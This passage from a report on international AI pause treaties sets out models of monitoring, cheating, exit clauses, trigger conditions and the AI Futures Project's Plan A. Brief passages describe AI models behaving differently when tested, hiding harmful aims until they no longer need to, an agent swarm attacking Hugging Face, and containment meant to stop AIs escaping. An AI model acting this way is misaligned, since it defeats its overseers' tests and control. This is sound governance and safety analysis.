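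These dates follow from illustrative assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The lag and catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The scores represent what governments think is at stake, and less optimistic ones can change the result completely. When Gan uses the much higher catastrophe risks from the paper's own simulation, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

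Cooperation starts late in that case because a race is so dangerous at first that a country would rather stay paused than restart when the other cheats. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and monitoring alone can't deter cheating. Safety research during the first six months makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible. More risk gives both countries more reason to pause, but beyond some point it also removes the threat that deters cheating.

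Gan sets the cost of pausing at 0.2. Under the same formulas, a cost of 0.3 would lower the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.4, and cooperation would end a little before month 12 instead of at month 18.9. If the risk of catastrophe in a race also rose, from the 40% that Gan assumes to 50%, cooperation would last until about month 22, even with the higher pause cost. At 60%, the threat to restart would fail.

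A longer response window would help too. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too short for a pause to begin unless monitoring became cheaper. This might surprise diplomats who expect equal powers to agree more easily. Matched safety research would also help. Gan estimates that if both countries promised the same amount and could verify it, cooperation would last until month 25.5, because the safer pause would be worth more to both.

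The window shrinks in this model because chips accumulate. A treaty that also stopped the production of training chips, as the hardwired pause would, could slow or even reverse the shrinking, although better training methods would still tend to shrink the window.

Successful deterrence in this model would not reassure everyone, because inspectors with a 32% chance of discovering a breakout have a 68% chance of missing it. The agreement relies on neither government attempting one, and a leader who misjudged the odds or valued victory more than Gan assumes might do so. Cutting the chance of missing a breakout to 10% at the start of the pause would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

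### How easily members can leave

A member might also leave openly because a country outside the agreement is catching up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model, while some other states have not. Finke proposes that the agreement run for five years, with a possible two-year extension. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event.

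The four-month period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. Members that saw an outsider start building one could therefore leave in time to stay ahead. The period is shorter than in most treaties, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

An exit clause makes joining less risky for a government that does not know how much a pause will cost in three years. If the cost rises too far, the government can leave legally instead of cheating. But if one country outside the pause can undo its benefit, the clause lets any member end the pause for everyone. Finke would omit the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because exits have caused trouble before. Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The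 United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty prevented it from developing defences against new threats.

Finke's fixed notice period may also be too long in the later years. By month 31.8 of Gan's example, the follower needs only about 4.2 months to overtake the frozen leader, and the time keeps falling. If outsiders' computing power grew in the same way, members that waited four months before restarting could lose their lead before Finke's five years were over. The comparison is rough because Finke's cap on computing power still allows better training methods, so members would keep improving their models while the outsider caught up. But the safe notice period depends on how quickly outsiders can train, which nobody can determine five years ahead.

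### Monitoring emissions and monitoring training

Climate agreements do not face this kind of deadline. Governments estimate most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas it burns, and power stations are hard to hide. Late discovery does little harm. If a country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions secretly exceeded its limit by 10% for two years, the world would emit 1% more in those years, and other governments would still have decades to respond. In Gan's example, by contrast, a follower that began cheating in month 24 would overtake the leader in less than six months.

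The reward for cheating also differs, because a country that breaks an emissions limit saves some money, while one that secretly builds the most capable AI might gain power over the others. Climate agreements can therefore manage with late and imperfect reports, but an AI pause needs prompt and reliable ones. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If governments thought those secrets were worth as much as the inspections cost, the total cost would double, and in Gan's example the pause would never begin.

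## Early pauses, late pauses and pauses set off by a trigger

A government that thinks a limit would cost twice what it is worth will refuse it today but might accept it later. If the cost falls by 12% a year, as the price of solar panels has, the limit becomes acceptable in about five and a half years, even if the government's estimate of the danger stays the same. If the cost doubles every year, waiting helps only if that estimate grows faster still. The limit becomes acceptable in less than two years if the estimate triples every year, but the government moves further from agreeing if it grows by only half each year.

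Waiting can also make a willing government unwilling. Suppose a government values a limit at twice what it would cost today. If the cost doubles each year while the value grows by half each year, the government will stop being willing in about two and a half years. Nobody knows whether the cost and value of limiting AI are changing this way.

### Reasons to pause early

Supporters of an immediate pause doubt that governments could stop AI at the last safe moment. Officials would first have to win over the public, work out how to track chips, and negotiate with other governments, probably more than once. Treaties often take effect a year or two after leaders sign them, and AI would keep improving throughout. Sceptics reply that a frightened American government could order a handful of companies to stop within days and settle the details later. That might work within the United States, but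 the government would still need time to convince China of the danger and agree on inspections.

An early pause might make later ones easier. It would leave behind trained inspectors and a register of chips, and it would show people who think a pause is impossible that governments can carry one out. Covid suggests that an early pause could make later ones either easier or harder. Governments learned to get vaccines developed and distributed very quickly, but lockdowns also created new opposition. A pause that left existing models in use would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown, so it might cause less anger.

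The temptation to keep developing AI would probably be greatest once AI could do most human work. A company that stopped then would certainly give up enormous profits to avoid a catastrophe that might never happen. People who face that choice can easily persuade themselves that the risk is small. AI that could help with safety research could also help make AI more capable, and would probably be better at improving capabilities because progress there is easier to measure. If a few people with a good model could do research that once took a large team, inspectors would have much more trouble finding a secret project.

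In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, and inspectors would supervise any training run above 10^22. The limit is lower than today's frontier, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train.

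Better training methods would gradually weaken this limit. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a run at the limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after two years. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They warn that delay could make any such treaty impossible to verify, because chips may spread, more companies may learn to make them, and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

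Waiting until AI can do AI research would also make a pause more expensive. Inspectors under the draft treaty would check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, which they would generally allow. But if existing models could do the research, running them could improve AI. Governments would then have to halt much of the inference a pause was supposed to spare, or at least inspect what the models were working on.

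### Reasons to wait

Researchers can probably learn more about controlling dangerous AI from models that are nearly dangerous than from weak ones. *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. Some favoured a "surgical" pause, arguing that if American companies were about to build dangerous AI and Chinese companies were two years behind, the Americans should pause then, study their models for almost two years, and resume just before China caught up. An earlier pause would use up the same lead on weaker models.

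The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter, although many participants had signed the letter. Companies would have needed more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway. Chips would have kept improving during the pause, so AI might have advanced in one large jump afterwards instead of in smaller steps that researchers could study. A surgical pause requires knowing how close dangerous AI is and how far behind the rival is. Its supporters advise leaving a large margin for error on both, which moves the pause earlier.

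A pause that looked needless could also make the next one harder. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that warnings can be taken less seriously if governments ignore them and nothing terrible happens. Even a pause that prevented a disaster might look needless, because the public would never see the disaster. Governments could reduce this problem by stating in advance what researchers should learn during the pause, so that people could judge it by whether they learned it.

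Waiting might also bring new supporters for a pause. Some advocates of an immediate pause accept that job losses could eventually create enough support to outweigh the economic incentive to continue developing AI.

### Two models of when to slow down

Bostrom, a philosopher, has worked out when people alive today should want superintelligence, leaving aside future generations. He assumes that without it they have 40 years left to live on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, building it at once gives people a longer expected life whenever:

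(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

Delay can still be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk fast enough. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. If the risk is 20% now, a year's delay raises life expectancy only if it cuts the risk to about 18% or less. This requirement is about 200 times stricter than the one Jones's method set for a pause costing 1% of American output, because Bostrom counts the centuries of life people would lose by dying before superintelligence arrives.

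In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is a few years at most, and often zero when the risk starts low. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have a finished system to study. For many of his settings, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before releasing it widely. In another version, the developer does not know how risky the system is and runs safety tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to release the system soon if it keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

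This plan assumes that a developer with a finished system can resist releasing it when its profits and its fear of rivals are probably greatest. A dangerous system might also do harm inside the company before anyone released it. Bostrom says his results do not imply a policy, because nobody controls the timing. Counting future generations would also change the answer, since he showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can then be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction.

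Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion, but about how fast people should adopt a technology, not when developers should build it. In their model, each part of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to cause a disaster, and a sector already using it might then be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology, the greater the damage. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the simplest case, a sector should switch when:

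N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (r − g_O) + (d − 1) × N / (r − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, which improve at rates g_N and g_O. μ is the probability that the new technology is the harmful kind, and λ is the yearly chance that disaster strikes if it is. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, the damage is d times N, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the sector's yearly gain from switching, and the right side is its expected loss.

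Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of harm, an expected wait of 20 years for the disaster, a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and a 4% discount rate. The old technology improves by 2% a year. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times its output, the right choice after 40 years without one depends on how fast the new technology improves. At 2.6% a year, switching gains the sector 27% of its old yearly output against an expected loss of 19%, so it should switch. At 3.8% a year, the gain is 105% but the expected loss is 172%, so it should wait. Full adoption across the economy should take about 40 years at the slower rate of improvement and almost 60 at the faster one.

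A faster-improving technology therefore calls for more patience if the possible damage is large. If the damage would be small, faster improvement calls for less patience. In the model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

They also point out that early use in a few sectors might reveal dangers sooner, which their main model rules out. Quartz also mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a rival country might develop more dangerous AI in the meantime. An AI pause would not slow adoption of existing AI systems, so the model does not directly support one. It does suggest starting with strict limits and relaxing them as evidence of safety accumulates, whereas a trigger lets development continue until there is evidence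 of danger.

### Would governments honour a trigger?

Governments could agree now to pause AI development when a stated condition is met, and let it continue until then. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company argued for conditional pauses in the 2023 debate. By then OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had made similar promises, with what Alexander called "varying levels of believability". In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers verifiably did the same. Amodei's checkpoints and OpenAI's capability thresholds are also conditions, but they would let a developer continue once it showed that a model was safe.

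A pause can also end when a condition is met. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim proposed an AI agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. Governments would pause frontier training until the agency existed. It would then examine new frontier models and let smaller ones through quickly. Alexander expected such an agency to block useful models as well as dangerous ones, but thought that people who feared for the world's survival might accept this.

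Choosing a trigger for a pause is difficult. Inspectors can check the size of a training run fairly easily, but size is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Tests of a model's abilities are more relevant, but governments could dispute the results, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable AI with harmful aims might conceal them until it no longer needed to. The clearest evidence could therefore come too late.

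Governments might also break the promise when the time came. Suppose two governments promise in 2027 to pause once a test shows that AI can do most AI research. At that time, a pause would cost each of them $100 billion a year, and each values the reduction in danger at $200 billion. The test gives that result in 2030, when the cost has doubled three times to $800 billion and each government values the reduction at $600 billion. Each would then be $200 billion better off ignoring the promise or disputing the result. They would keep the promise if the result frightened them enough to raise their estimate of the danger by a third. A trigger therefore needs to be something both governments would find alarming.

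Climate agreements had no trigger like this, but they do show how countries behave when the cost of keeping a promise changes. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when meeting its target became expensive, while members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits as substitutes became cheaper. If the cost of pausing AI rises, Canada is the more worrying precedent, although its government never thought that missing the target might threaten the country's survival.

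Governments could make a trigger more credible by preparing to carry it out. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments will probably miss the chance for a proportionate response if they wait until the risks are unmistakable before building the capacity to regulate AI. Chip registers and trained inspectors would at least remove the excuse that a pause was impractical. Two governments could also agree on a ceiling that rises only when both consent. Stalling would then leave the limit in place, whereas under an ordinary trigger either government can prevent a pause by stalling, because both must act to stop AI.

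### The security incidents of 2026

An accident could trigger a pause without any prior agreement. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI halted some training for a time, and Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

None of this produced a binding limit. China's response to the Beijing smog of 2013 was much stronger, perhaps because millions of people could see and breathe the pollution. The attack on Hugging Face mainly harmed a company that most people had never heard of. It seems to have persuaded some people already worried about AI to support slowing down sooner, but it did not persuade the American president.

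Campaigners for a pause hope a worse incident would change more minds, but governments that rely on one would have to guess how bad it needed to be, and they might react in a hurry. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. The AI Futures Project published its own plan in July, days before the attack.

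### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a co-author, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

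| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments make a deal, declare their chips and halt new training runs while they negotiate the details |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% a year |
| About 2035 | Training pauses at the level of the best human experts |
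| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work |
| 2040 | Development resumes and leads to superintelligence |

Plan A thus has an early pause, to give the governments time to set up inspections, and a late one, when researchers would have the most capable help. During the late pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on making more advanced systems safe, inside data centres designed to stop them escaping. If the problem remained unsolved, the pause could continue beyond 2040.

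The plan asks both countries to move all their AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect. Companies would have to open their research to outsiders but would keep their finished models private. According to *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate matters because the plan relies on finishing before a cheat could.

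Alexander gives other reasons for not stretching the slowdown over fifty years. Training may become so cheap that inspectors can no longer find it, and treaties tend to break down. The last of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

The AI Futures Project has also considered an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S. It would prefer Plan S if it expected the deal to last and expected more capable AI to add little to safety research. But according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it thinks even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade and leave countries to race again in worse conditions.

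Plan A allows world output to grow about 200-fold by the end of the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Governments in Plan A use the new wealth to pay every citizen a dividend, which helps make job losses bearable. If growth were closer to 15%, they would have much less to share, and it would be harder to win voters' support for the plan.

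Fast growth also affects the cost of the second pause. The countries agree to limit their economies to doubling each year at most, partly to stop one from outgrowing the other. As long as existing models could support that much growth, stopping training would reduce output little further, although the cap itself might reduce it a lot. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that the countries could negotiate the caps. In 2032 each new robot would need a permit costing about $200,000, and the reviewer expects even that to slow growth significantly.

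If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more computing power to race with. This is the problem behind Gan's shrinking response window. In the scenario, each country addresses it by building its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each country would be expected to destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them. But a government that had spent trillions of dollars on chips might hesitate, and the country with more left to lose would have the stronger reason to delay.

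The deal's timing is another weakness. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the 2029 agreement in his scenario. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which would also slow China, and then invite China to match the rules.

The authors gave a 5–20% chance that governments would adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo discussed the plan with Rodriguez two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so the estimate does not suggest that he saw the attack as a turning point. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out the plan. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.
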